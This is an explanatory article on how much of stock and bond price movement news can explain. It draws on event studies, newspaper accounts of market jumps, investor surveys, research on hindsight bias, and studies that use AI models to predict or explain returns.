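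The highest estimate of the role of news comes from the broadest list of events. In *What moves markets?*, Kerssenfischer and Schmeling (2022) collected almost 100,000 scheduled announcements and more than 1,000 unscheduled events, such as terrorist attacks and credit downgrades, from 2002 to 2020. For each asset, they kept only the types of announcement that regularly raised volatility, between 55 and 85 of more than 400. All the movement in windows from 15 minutes before each event to 30 minutes after it made up about half of the variance of bond yields and share prices in the United States and the euro area, and roughly 40% for American shares. Unscheduled events, which studies that use only official statistics leave out, made up about 2% of the windows but accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance.

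The estimate counts all the price movement in those 45 minutes as caused by the news. Some of it would have happened anyway, though Kerssenfischer and Schmeling checked that their events captured much more movement than chance would. They also found that the effects were generally still there up to three months later. The effects of trading pressure would more likely have faded, so this suggests investors had learned something lasting.

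### What the text of the news explains

Predicting a price change from the content of an announcement is harder than showing that the two happened together. *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026) tried to make such predictions using about 466,000 8-K filings from 2014 to 2023. American companies must submit these reports within four business days of an important event, such as quarterly results, a major contract or the departure of an executive. A language model turned each filing into a list of numbers. A formula fitted to filings from other periods then used those numbers to predict the share's return minus the market's. The model's training text ended in 2013, so it contained nothing about what happened after the filings.

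The text of the filings accounted for 5.5% of the variance in returns on the day of the filing. The figure was 3.3% for the largest third of companies, 5.8% for the smallest third, and 11.7% for filings about major agreements. These figures are low partly because the formula was simple and the model read only the first 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each filing. But the small part of the movement that the text explained accounted for 28% of the relationship between a day's price change and the company's sales growth over the following year.

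In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) studied days when the relevant news is easy to find. They gave AI models the transcript of each company's earnings call, in which executives present the quarter's results and answer questions, and asked them to predict how the share price would react. The test covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025 and ran in real time, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

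The traditional explanation for a reaction to earnings is the *earnings surprise*, the difference between the reported profit per share and the analysts' average forecast. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* puts its R-squared at only about 5%, and Koijen and Levy's abstract gives 8% for standard benchmarks. Their presentation reports 11% to 16% with AI models' predictions added. The best system revised a rulebook after each round of mistakes and reached 17% to 19% with Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models have come out since.

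Many of the rules concerned what investors already expected. One set, from a different method of improving the prompts, instructed the model to treat record profits and 20% growth as neutral, because a successful company's share price already reflects them. The fall in Nvidia's share price after its record results in November 2026 fits this advice. The method reduced the models' errors by about 30%, mainly by making their forecasts less optimistic overall. It did little to help them tell which shares would do better than others, so R-squared barely improved.

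The announcement may cause more than 20% of the movement on these days even though the R-squared is below 20%. Koijen and Levy expect the true fraction to be far higher than anyone has managed to predict. If a company's stock drops 12% seconds after its results come out, the results are almost certainly the reason, even if nobody could have predicted the drop from the transcript.

### Why the percentages differ

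The studies give figures from about 5% to 50%, but they are answers to different questions.

| Study | Movement to explain | What counts as explained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and colleagues | Monthly returns on the whole American market | Movement that goes with seven economic series | 15–19%, or up to 39% with later data |
| Roll | Daily changes in large companies' shares | Movement in step with the economy and the industry | 20% |
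| Boudoukh and colleagues | Company-specific changes | Movement linked to identified company news | 49.6% overnight, 12.4% in trading hours |
| Kerssenfischer and Schmeling | Changes in American share prices | All movement in the 45 minutes around important news | About 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | Changes on days with an 8-K filing, net of the market | Movement that a formula predicts from the text | 5.5% |
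| Koijen and Levy | Changes on earnings days | Movement that AI models and standard measures predict | 17–19% |

The rows give shares of different totals. Suppose a company's shares move four times as much on its four earnings days as on the other 248 trading days of the year. Variance is based on squared moves, so each earnings day counts as much as 16 ordinary days, and the four together account for about a fifth of the year's variance. Explaining 20% of the variance on those four days would therefore explain about 4% of the year's. Kerssenfischer and Schmeling give a similar example from an earlier study, in which economic surprises explained around 30% of the changes in bond yields within half an hour of an announcement. That was only 3% of all changes in yields, because few half-hours contain an announcement.

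The rule for what counts as explained matters as much. Kerssenfischer and Schmeling count a move as explained if it came at the right time, whatever its size or direction. This tends to overstate the effect of the events on their list, though it leaves out the effect of any event not on the list. Wang and colleagues count only what their formula could predict from the words, which understates the effect because a price can react to a meaning that the formula missed. The timing studies are more informative about whether news causes most movement, while the text studies are more informative about whether a reader of the news could say which way a price would go, and how far. The text studies found that a reader mostly could not.

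A large share of movement remains unexplained in every row. Economists have proposed several causes, including kinds of information that no news feed records.

### Changes in the return that investors want

A little discount-rate news can move a share price a lot. Suppose a share will pay $2 next year, the payout will grow by 3% a year forever, and investors want a return of 5%. The share is then worth $2 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $100. If investors instead want 5.25%, it is worth $2 ÷ 0.0225, or about $89. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point, which newspapers would probably not report, has cut the price by 11%. Lowering expected growth from 3% to 2.75% has the same effect, so we can't tell from the price alone whether investors have had discount-rate news or cash-flow news.

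The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller showed in 1988 how to tell cash-flow news from discount-rate news afterwards. If the price rises relative to payouts, then payouts must later grow faster, or later returns must be lower, or the price must stay high relative to payouts. Cash-flow news shows up as faster payout growth and discount-rate news as lower returns. In 2011 John Cochrane argued that, for the American market as a whole, almost all the variation in the ratio of prices to dividends had come from changes in expected returns. For individual companies, Tuomo Vuolteenaho found that cash-flow news dominates, according to Wang and colleagues.

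Discount rates could therefore explain many large market moves without any news about profits, but this explanation is hard to check for any one move. In the example, investors who demand 5.25% instead of 5% should then earn 0.25 percentage points more each year. The market's annual returns have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so detecting the difference reliably would take about 10,000 years of data.

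Researchers can still look for a pattern across many moves. Cutler and colleagues note that returns have tended to be low after periods when prices were high relative to profits or dividends. That could be because investors had been content with a lower return or because prices had simply been too high, as Cutler and colleagues were inclined to think. Economists who explain the market by discount rates therefore need some independent sign that investors had become more or less willing to bear risk, since otherwise "discount-rate news" is just a name for the part that cash flows don't explain.

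Quick reversals are even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that price moves on days without news partly reversed within a week, which they say could result from either an overreaction or a brief change in the return investors wanted.

### Information that reaches prices through trading

Someone who has studied a company closely may know something that no reporter does, and when that person buys, the price rises. Such private information should affect prices only while people can trade. Kenneth French and Richard Roll tested this in 1986 using data from the second half of 1968, when the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays to catch up on paperwork while companies, government offices and newspapers worked as usual. If public news moved prices, the change from Tuesday's close to Thursday's should have had about twice the variance of a normal one-day change, but its variance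 was only slightly higher. French and Roll concluded that private information was the main reason prices move so much more when the exchange is open, though they thought trading also added some errors to prices.

Private information should have a lasting effect on a share's price, because it moves the price toward what the share is really worth. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *What moves stock prices?*, used this idea to divide the daily movement of American shares from 1960 to 2015 by cause. They measured how each share's price responded to market moves, to unusual buying or selling, and to everything else, and then followed the price until it settled. They classed movement that faded as noise, which made up 31% of the variance. They classed lasting changes after unusual buying or selling as private information, which made up 24%. Market-wide information accounted for 8%. They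 classed the remaining 37% as public information, meaning lasting changes specific to the company that trading in its shares did not explain.

These labels depend on assumptions that Brogaard and colleagues call debatable. The study did not examine news stories, so "public" means only that the price changed permanently without unusual trading. If an investor reads a public report, understands it better than others and buys, the resulting price change counts as private information. Noise rose until the mid-1990s and then fell sharply.

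Other work gives weaker support to private information as an explanation for price moves. Cornell (1990), in *Volume And R2*, reasoned that heavy trading is a sign of private information or a trading frenzy, so leaving out high-volume days should make shares follow the market more closely. It did, but only weakly. Joulin and colleagues doubted that private information could cause sudden jumps, because an investor with a valuable secret would buy slowly to avoid giving it away. Their argument does not rule out private information as a cause of slower moves.

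Investors may still learn a lot on a day with no public news. Trading can reveal what a few people know, as in the example of the dealer who raises his price after a purchase. *Does public financial news resolve asymmetric information* adds that some investors trade on information before it is public, so the announcement may come after the move it explains. Investors can also learn something new when somebody analyses an old fact properly, and Cutler and colleagues suggested that some volatility comes from investors re-examining what they already knew. Investors can even learn from nothing happening, as forecasters do while a treaty stays unsigned.

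### Money moving in and out

Prices can also move because of who has money to invest. Many funds must keep a fixed proportion of their assets in shares, and they buy or sell to maintain it. In a simplified example, one fund owns every share in the country. It holds $80 of shares and $20 of bonds, and must keep 80% of its assets in shares. Savers then add $1 in cash. The fund tries to buy shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until shares again make up 80% of the fund. That happens when the shares are worth $84 and the whole fund is worth $105. The extra $1 has raised the value of the market by $4 without any news about the companies.

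Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that a dollar moved into American shares raises their total value by about five dollars. The estimate depends on few investors selling when prices rise for no good reason, whereas many economists had assumed that plenty would.

If flows matter this much, large moves should follow shifts of money between investors, with or without news. Hedge funds' forced sales of Treasuries in April 2025 are a plausible example from the bond market. The finding that the largest trades do not cause the largest jumps is evidence against attributing a sudden move to one big order. But we can infer little from it about the effect of millions of small purchases over a month, which is how most savings enter the market.

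Flows are hard to identify because every purchase is also a sale. This means "more buyers than sellers" can't explain a price change. A researcher has to show which group of investors wanted to buy, and that they had a reason other than news about the companies. Waiting to see whether the price falls back doesn't settle the question. In the example of the fund, the price stays high as long as the savers leave their dollar in, just as it would if they had bought because of good news.

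In *What moves markets*, a short account of their work, Kerssenfischer and Schmeling point out that an announcement may move prices by changing expectations or by setting off trades and flows that may be irrational. With their 45-minute windows, they would count both as effects of news.

### Stories

In *Narrative Economics*, Robert Shiller argued that popular stories about the economy spread from person to person much as diseases do, and that people buy, sell or save because of them. A story spreads while each believer convinces more than one other person, and fades when people lose interest. If Shiller is right, a price could rise for months because more people keep hearing a story that was already public at the start. A researcher looking for news on each of those days would find none.

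Cutler and colleagues had described how a few investors with firm views could push prices a long way, because most investors don't work out what a share is worth and accept the market price as a fair guide. They noted that in the crash of October 1987 the great majority of shares did not change hands. Either the owners of those shares had all cut their estimates of what American business was worth by about a fifth, and it is difficult to say what they could have learned to justify that, or they took the new prices as given.

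If stories move prices, investors should overreact to vague and exciting subjects, and prices should later reverse. Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*. They removed the part of news text that could be predicted from a company's existing characteristics, and the rest helped to predict share returns up to 18 months ahead. Investors had underreacted to negative news and news about numbers, and overreacted to ambiguous topics that were getting a lot of attention. This supports the idea that attention moves prices apart from facts, but it does not show that a story spread from person to person, since many people can misread the same headline on their own.

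To show that a story caused a price to rise, a researcher would need to measure how far the story had spread before the price moved. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a rising price also gives people a strong reason to repeat the story. Once a company's shares have doubled, people who would never have mentioned it start talking about it, and they usually offer an explanation for the rise.

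## How reliable are explanations written after the move?

People who look for an explanation of a big move nearly always find one, so finding one is weak evidence that it is correct.

Suppose 30% of a market's big moves have a cause that a careful observer could identify, such as a surprise from the central bank. The other 70% come from forced selling, a shortage of offers or many small pieces of news. Suppose also that stories that could plausibly explain a big move arrive at random, at an average of two a day. The chance of at least one such story on a given day is then 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

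Out of 100 big moves, 30 have an identifiable cause. The observer finds a story for all 30, but also for about 61 of the other 70. So about 91 moves have a story, and at most 30 of those stories are right. Finding a story raises the chance that a move has an identifiable cause from 30% to 33%.

A stricter observer might accept only stories that point the right way. If one story a day does so on average, the chance of a match on a day without a real cause falls to 63%. That leaves 44 accidental matches alongside the 30 real causes, so the probability that a match is the real cause rises to about 40%. This rule helps only if the observer decides which way a story points before seeing the price. Otherwise the same story can be made to fit opposite moves, as when Saddam Hussein's capture was used to explain a rise in bonds and, within half an hour, a fall.

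To reach 80%, the observer would need a standard that every real cause met but that other stories met on only about one day in nine. Failing to find a story is better evidence than finding one. In the example, nine of the 100 moves have no story, and none of them has an identifiable cause.

### What newspapers wrote about 8,000 jumps

In their working paper *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues studied 8,049 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets. The American data go back to 1900, the British to 1930 and the rest to the 1980s. In the United States, they counted any daily rise or fall of at least 2.5% as a jump, which gave 1,179 jumps by 2023. Those jumps fell on 3.5% of trading days but made up half of the total squared movement.

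More than 45 trained readers read newspaper accounts published before the market reopened, covering four to six newspapers for most American jumps. They put each reporter's explanation into one of 17 categories, such as corporate earnings, monetary policy or "unknown". They also scored how confident the reporter sounded and how easy the article was to classify. They were to record what the reporter believed without judging whether it was right.

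Newspapers cited news about the economy most often, for between a quarter and a third of jumps depending on the country and period. In the markets outside the United States and Britain, they attributed about 6% of jumps simply to moves in foreign stock markets, which doesn't explain why those foreign markets moved. For 17% of the American jumps since 1900, they gave no reason or wrote that nobody knew.

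Newspapers gave an explanation for about 90% of American market jumps between 1945 and 2019. That is almost exactly the 91% in the example above, where only 30% of moves had an identifiable cause. But the figure is also consistent with most jumps having a real cause. Baker and colleagues looked at a small random sample of ordinary days and found that 43% of the articles offered no explanation. If reporters were equally restrained after a jump without a cause, they would explain only 57% of such jumps, and about 78% of all jumps would need a real cause to bring the total to 90%. This estimate depends on how willing reporters are to write that nobody knows why the market moved. Editors probably accept that more easily after a quiet day than after a 4% drop, so the true share of jumps with a real cause may well be below 78%.

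The share of jumps that newspapers left unexplained fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years in both the United States and Britain. Reporters also became more confident in their explanations, and different readings of the coverage agreed more often. Baker and colleagues combined these measures into an index of clarity, which rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in the United States between the 1920s and the 2010s. They credit better economic statistics, more open companies, cheaper information and more professional reporting.

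A growing supply of stories could produce much of the same trend. If 30% of moves had an identifiable cause throughout, the unexplained share would fall from 35% to 10% as the number of plausible stories rose from 0.7 to about two a day. The rise in agreement is some evidence against this explanation, because reporters with more stories to choose from should choose differently more often. It does not rule the explanation out, since reporters may also have come to rely on the same sources. Baker and colleagues say they did not examine whether the size of jumps had come to reflect economic news more closely.

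### Testing the newspapers' explanations

Baker and colleagues checked newspapers' explanations against the calendar. Since 1994, jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy have been about 3.5 percentage points more likely on the last day of a Federal Reserve rate meeting, or the day after, than on other days. But reporters also know when the Fed meets, which could influence their explanations. Jumps of any kind happened on about 3.4% of trading days after 1980. If random jumps were as common near meetings as at other times, and reporters blamed the Fed for nearly all of them, the result would be much the same. The St. Louis Fed's count of jumps within half an hour of announcements is much better evidence that the Fed moves prices, because few random jumps would happen in so short a time.

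A second check compared the explanations with how shares in different industries moved. If a newspaper wrote that shares rose because a bank rescue had become more likely, bank shares should have risen especially strongly, and they did. But the reporter had already seen which shares led the market and may have chosen the explanation for that reason.

The timing of price changes within the day gives stronger support. On days with a clear explanation, more of the movement tended to fall within a single 15-minute period. Fewer stories coincide with a sudden move, so a match is less likely to be chance. If two stories a day arrive at random during trading hours, the chance that at least one falls in a particular 15-minute period is about 7%, against 86% for the whole day. In the opening example, a match within 15 minutes would raise the probability of a real cause from 30% to about 85%. However,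 clarity accounted for less than 4% of the variation in how concentrated the day's movement was.

Another way to test explanations is to check whether they predict something the reporter could not yet have seen. Markets were calmer after jumps that newspapers attributed to monetary policy than after other jumps. Volatility over the next two weeks was lower by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, after allowing for the size of the jump and earlier volatility. The attribution therefore helps predict volatility, but perhaps only because it shows that the central bank had acted. A surprise rate cut could calm investors in the following weeks whether or not it caused that day's rise.

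Jumps with clearer explanations were also followed by lower volatility, but this result is weaker. Markets were more volatile for at least two weeks before and after a jump that reporters struggled to explain. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for volatility before the jump, the link with volatility afterwards shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Most likely, turbulent periods produce many jumps that are hard to explain; there is little sign that a clear explanation reduces volatility.

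Newspapers also explained rises and falls differently. Since 1980, they have attributed 47% of upward jumps in the United States to government or central-bank policy, but only 22% of downward ones. After a fall of 20% over three months, an upward jump that newspapers credited to monetary policy or government spending became about five times as likely. Governments and central banks do try to support the economy after a crash, so many of these attributions may be right. But turbulent markets also have more large rebounds for no particular reason, and reporters can nearly always find an official announcement to credit. Baker and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some bias, but they point out that the pattern appeared only for monetary policy and government spending, so reporters were not crediting policy in general with rises.

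### When journalists agree

On 26 December 2018 the American stock market rose 5%. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that "investors and traders were left scratching their heads". *The New York Times* credited early reports of strong holiday shopping. The *Los Angeles Times* offered three explanations, including an American government delegation's upcoming trip to China.

Such disagreement is common. Baker and colleagues calculated how often two readings of the coverage of a jump put it in the same category.

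| Which readings | 1900–1979 | 1980–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Both of *The Wall Street Journal* | 77% | 78% |
| Any two, from all the papers | 46% | 58% |
| What chance alone would give | 13% | 19% |

Agreement is far above chance, so reporters are not picking reasons at random. But the 58% agreement rate for 1980–2023 limits how often they can be right. If every jump has one main cause, two readings that name different causes can't both be correct. At best, both are right in the 58% of cases where they agree and one is right in the other 42%, for an average of 79%. This limit applies to the explanations as the study recorded them, because some of the disagreement comes from the people who classified the articles, who differed even over a single newspaper.

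Newspapers can agree on why the market moved and all be wrong. Reporters tend to read the same newswires, call the same analysts and share the same ideas about what moves markets. If the market drops at random on a day with one prominent story, every paper will probably name that story. Their agreement therefore shows which story was most prominent. It would be better evidence of the cause if the reporters had worked from separate information.

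Baker and colleagues arrived at the same main reason as Cutler and colleagues for 65% of the 50 large moves that the latter had looked up in the *New York Times*, and for 80% of the moves with above-average clarity. This agreement shows that researchers can record newspaper explanations fairly consistently, but it calls for the same caution because both studies relied on reporters' judgment.

### What changes when the reader knows the answer

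Researchers can use an AI model to compare an explanation written with knowledge of the move to a reading of the same news without it. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* for S&P 500 companies between January and July 2026. They used decision models, which answer set questions with probabilities instead of writing text, and they hid company names and removed any mention of price moves from the news. They fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results for the test period.

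The researchers removed the part of each share's daily move that followed the market and its industry, then measured how much of the remaining variance they could predict from a model's reading of that day's news. They could predict 0.25% with a model they had trained themselves and 0.82% with a commercial model, d1-ultra. These figures are far below most of those in earlier studies, partly because they include days when a company had no relevant news.

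Next they also showed d1-ultra the day's move and asked it for an explanation. Adding its answer raised the share of variance "explained" to 15.8%, and to 37.5% on days with news. The added information was the outcome, so most of the 15.8% measures how well a reader who knows the outcome can fit the news to it.

Over the following week, moves that the model rated as well explained held up no better than the others, and if anything reversed slightly more. They should have lasted longer if the explanations had picked out the moves that reflected real information. This does not prove that the explained moves were noise, because the unexplained ones may have reflected information too, for example from investors who knew something the press did not. The program that Boudoukh and colleagues used did separate lasting moves from passing ones, at least for extreme moves, and it classified stories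 by their text and not by what the price had done.

The 15.8% comes from a single commercial model released in October 2026, after the period it was tested on, so its training data may have included some of that period. The model also picked the right company out of four in 74% of cases with the names hidden, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company had. Knowledge of the period would have raised the 0.82% as well, so the true figure for a reader without that knowledge may be lower.

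Two of the six researchers work for Zanista AI, which sells the news feed used in the study, and a third works for TailState Intelligence, which prepared the data. These ties are a reason to treat the results with caution, though a company that sells news has little to gain from a finding that news explains less than 1% of a share's own movement.

*Explaining Realized Returns* (Kelly, Su and Zhang, 2026) uses generative AI to revisit Roll's question for the market as a whole. According to Dehkordi and colleagues, the method explains the market's returns by the reasons given in daily market summaries. Can we measure causes from summaries written after the close?

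A summary's author knows how the day ended. Suppose a summary revealed only whether the market had risen or fallen, and nothing about the causes. A researcher could then predict an average-sized rise for every "up" day and an average-sized fall for every "down" day. The R-squared of that prediction is roughly the square of the ratio of the average size of a daily move to the standard deviation. If daily returns follow a bell curve, this comes to 2/π, or 64%. For the American market between 1941 and 1987, when the average move was 0.56% and the standard deviation 0.82%, it comes to about 47%, so the word "up" or "down" alone could account for nearly half of the variance in daily returns.

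Most summaries reveal the size of a move as well as its direction. A writer who has just watched a 4% fall will choose weightier reasons and stronger verbs than one who has watched a 0.4% fall. A high R-squared from summaries is therefore an upper limit on how much of the move their reasons explain.

Researchers could get closer to causes by separating the reasons from the outcome. For example, they could remove every hint about prices from a reason such as "hopes of a rate cut" and ask someone who does not know the date which way the market should have moved, and how far. They could also check whether the same reason had the same effect on days they had not yet examined. If "hopes of a rate cut" accompanies rises of 3% and rises of 0.1% about equally often, it explains little about the size of a rise.

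Forecasting avoids this problem because the forecaster commits to an answer before the move. Koijen, who worked with Levy on using earnings calls to forecast, told Chicago Booth Review that forecasting such moves is a "surprisingly challenging task" for people, even with AI.

### Asking the investors

Another way to find the cause of a move is to ask the people who traded. Robert Shiller did so after the crash of October 1987. Within the week, he sent questionnaires to 2,000 wealthy individuals and 1,000 professional investors, and almost 900 replied. He published the results that November.

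Shiller listed news stories from the days before the crash and asked investors how important each had been to them. No story or rumour from the day of the crash or the weekend before it stood out. Investors rated the price falls themselves highest. Most buyers and most sellers said they had thought the market was overpriced before the crash. When asked to choose, about two-thirds attributed the crash to investor psychology and one-third to fundamentals such as profits or interest rates.

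The survey is good evidence against the idea that a particular piece of news caused the crash. If one had, many of the people who traded on it should have remembered it when they were surveyed a few days later. The survey is weaker evidence about what did cause the crash, because seven in ten of the people Shiller wrote to did not reply, and each reply counted equally even though a few large funds may have done much of the selling. Falling prices can cause further selling, as when a fund has a rule to sell after a certain loss. But "investor psychology" may be what people say when they can't think of anything else. Three days after the crash the market fell another 3.9%, and according to Baker and colleagues the newspapers gave no explanation for that either.

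The answers about what investors had thought before the crash are the least reliable, because people remember their earlier opinions badly once they know what happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those he told that the British had won gave it 57%. Those he told of a different outcome gave that one a higher probability instead. People who were told an outcome also rated facts that fitted it as more relevant. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but knowing it still affected their answers.

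Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same tendency in memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

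Like the people who had heard how the war ended, a market reporter already knows the outcome, and that knowledge affects which of the day's facts look important. Even an honest, careful reporter can therefore overestimate how predictable the move was. A prediction written in advance avoids this problem. Barry Ritholtz's forecast of a gain after Saddam's capture was on record before New York opened, so the Dow's small fall that day could count against it. If he had written that evening, he could easily have remembered expecting little.

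### People's reasons for their own decisions

Memory is only part of the difficulty, because people may never have known why they acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by to choose the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

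They argued that people asked for their reasons often look for a plausible cause, as an outsider would. In several studies, participants' explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. The two groups agreed because they had the same ideas about what usually influences people, and sometimes both were wrong.

A fund manager who says she sold because of an inflation report may therefore be giving the same explanation as the morning paper, for the same reason. Her account adds more if she wrote it down before she sold, or if it names something that an outsider who knew only the day's headlines would not have guessed.

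Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be right about their reasons when the real influence was easy to notice and was the kind of thing people expect to matter. Many trading decisions meet both conditions. If a lender demands repayment and a fund sells its bonds that afternoon to raise the money, the manager knows why she sold, and the loan documents and the time of the sale can confirm it. A decision to hold slightly fewer shares after a month of uneasy headlines is much harder to explain, even for the person who made it.

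## When can a move be credited to a particular event?

Explanations written after a move are unreliable largely because the writer can choose the event, the time span and the standard of proof after seeing the price. An *event study* removes much of that freedom. The researcher names the event first, then compares the price change around it with the change expected without it. The standard account, MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), traces the method to a 1933 study of stock splits. Economists have since used it to study mergers, elections, central-bank decisions and the response of bond yields to new AI models.

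### The steps of an event study

1. Date the event. The date that matters is when investors could first have learned of it. If a newspaper carries the story on Tuesday, traders may have known before Monday's close, so researchers usually include both days.
2. Choose the *event window*, the span of time over which to measure the change.
3. Estimate the normal change, usually from an earlier period such as the 250 trading days before the window, so that the event can't distort the estimate.
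4. Subtract the normal change from the actual one. The remainder is the *abnormal return*.
5. Compare the abnormal return with those on ordinary days.

The usual way to estimate a share's normal change is from its past relationship with the whole market:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return in the window and M is the market's. Beta (β) is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and alpha (α) is its average return when the market is flat.

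Suppose a share has a beta of 1.5 and an alpha of zero. On the day the company launches a product, the share rises 5% and the market rises 1%. The normal return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 3.5%. If abnormal returns on ordinary days follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, one at least that large, up or down, occurs on about one ordinary day in twelve. The 5% jump is therefore weak evidence that investors liked the product.

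Researchers get clearer answers by averaging many similar events, because unrelated price movements mostly cancel out. MacKinlay did this with 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies from 1989 to 1993. He counted an announcement as good news if profits beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, and as bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% after good news, −0.68% after bad news and −0.09% after the rest. The margin of error on each average was about ±0.2 percentage points, so only the good and bad news had a detectable effect.

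Over the 20 trading days before the announcement, shares in companies with good news had already gained about 1% more than normal, and those in companies with bad news had lost about 0.9%. That was nearly half of the total movement up to the day after the announcement. Some investors may have learned the results early. The analysts' forecasts also dated from the last month of the quarter, so later news may have made them out of date before the company reported.

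### When people already expected the event

Suppose a drug company's shares are worth $100 each if regulators reject its new drug and $110 if they approve it. If investors think approval is 80% likely, the shares trade at about $108. Approval then adds $2, or roughly 2%, though the company is worth 10% more with approval than with rejection. Rejection would cut the price by $8. A small price move therefore does not show that an event is unimportant.

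To recover the full effect, the researcher divides the move by the surprise, which is one minus the probability that investors had given the event. In the example, $2 ÷ 0.2 gives the full $10. The probability is hard to find, and Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, proposed taking it from prediction markets. An earlier study had given the Republican a 50% chance in every presidential election from 1928 to 1996, and had found that a Republican win raised share prices by a statistically insignificant 1.3%. When Snowberg and colleagues used the betting odds of the time instead, the estimate rose to 3.0% and became significant.

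Dividing a market move by a small surprise also magnifies any unrelated movement in it. *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2016) gives estimates for past elections. In 1948 bettors gave Harry Truman an 11% chance, and the market fell 4.56% when he won. The paper estimates that shares were worth 5.1% more under his Republican opponent, with a margin of error of about two points either way. In 1984 Ronald Reagan was an 83% favourite, and the market rose 0.31% when he was re-elected. The estimate for that year is 1.8%, with a margin of error of about eleven points either way, which is too imprecise to show which candidate was better for shares.

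Where there is no prediction market, option prices can help estimate how likely investors thought an event was. Options are contracts that pay off only if a price passes a set level, so their cost depends on how likely traders think a large move is. Langer and Lemoine (2019), in *What Were the Odds?*, used them to estimate that investors gave the 2016 American election result only a 10% chance. They also concluded that most OPEC meetings do not move the oil market partly because traders have already guessed the outcome.

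Some events have no usable date. While politicians debate a law for a year, prices gradually adjust to its likely effects, so there may be no price reaction left to measure on the day it takes effect.

### Half an hour around an announcement

Central-bank decisions suit the method well. The Federal Reserve publishes its decisions at a fixed time, and the prices of futures contracts on its interest rate show what traders expected. Researchers often measure the change in prices from ten minutes before the announcement to twenty minutes after it.

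The short window helps separate cause from effect. Over a whole month, the Fed may cut rates because the economy is weakening, and the weak economy may also push shares down, so a rate cut could appear to hurt shares. The economy hardly changes in half an hour, and the Fed has already made its decision. According to EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events*, Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner found in 2005 that an unexpected cut of a quarter of a percentage point raised American shares by about 1% in a day. Unexpected rate changes accounted for only 17% of the variance in daily returns in their study.

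A narrow window can show that an announcement moved prices without showing which part of it did. In 2018 the economists Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reported that when the Fed set rates unexpectedly high, professional forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth, although higher rates normally slow growth. They argued that the announcement also revealed that the Fed believed the economy was stronger than people had thought. If so, share prices react to both the higher rate and the Fed's view of the economy. A rate rise that would lower shares by 2% on its own might lower them by only 1%, because investors also expect higher profits.

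In 2023, Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argued instead that strong economic figures published before the meeting lead the Fed to raise rates and forecasters to expect more growth. The forecasts come from a monthly survey, so the half-hour window kept earlier news out of the interest-rate change but not out of the forecast change. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for the earlier figures, the puzzle largely disappeared, and the answers of forecasters they surveyed also pointed to public news. Their evidence suggests that the Fed's private view of the economy explains little of the puzzle, but the general warning holds for any announcement that also reveals the reasons for a decision.

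### How event studies go wrong

Researchers who choose the time window after seeing the price moves can get almost any answer. On the afternoon of the 2004 presidential election, leaked exit polls suggested that John Kerry was ahead. George W. Bush's chances on a prediction market fell by about 30 points, and share futures fell 0.7%. That evening, as the votes came in, his chances rose 65 points and the futures rose 1.3%. Snowberg and colleagues calculated that a Bush win was worth 2.3% to the market based on the first move and 2.0% based on the second. This close agreement is good evidence that the election news moved the futures, because the two moves went in opposite directions.

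They then worked out what a researcher without the prediction market might have found, using three reasonable starting times, three reasonable end times and three guesses at Bush's chances before the count. Across the 27 combinations, the estimated effect of his victory ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one combination gave the 2.1% they had found from the prediction market over the whole period.

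A second event can also fall inside the window. In 2006 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, resigned the next day. A study could have found that the change of control in the House of Representatives lowered share prices by more than 2%, or raised them by more than 2% if the window included the resignation. Snowberg and colleagues followed the prediction markets through the night and estimated that the change in the Senate lowered prices by 0.2% and that the change in the House had no detectable effect.

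The window used to measure a move can miss the effect of leaks if it starts too late and include unrelated movements if it starts too early. EventStudyTools reports that American shares rose by an average of 0.49% in the 24 hours before scheduled Fed announcements from 1994 to 2011, and by 0.09% from 2016 to 2019. A half-hour window leaves this rise out, while a window that begins a day earlier credits it to a decision the Fed had not yet published.

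With few events, a study will usually miss a modest effect. MacKinlay calculated how often the standard test would detect a true effect of 1% in shares whose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. With a single event, the test detects the effect 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. The detection rate rises to 61% with 20 events and 94% with 50. With only weekly prices for those 50 events, it drops to 35%, and with monthly prices to 12%.

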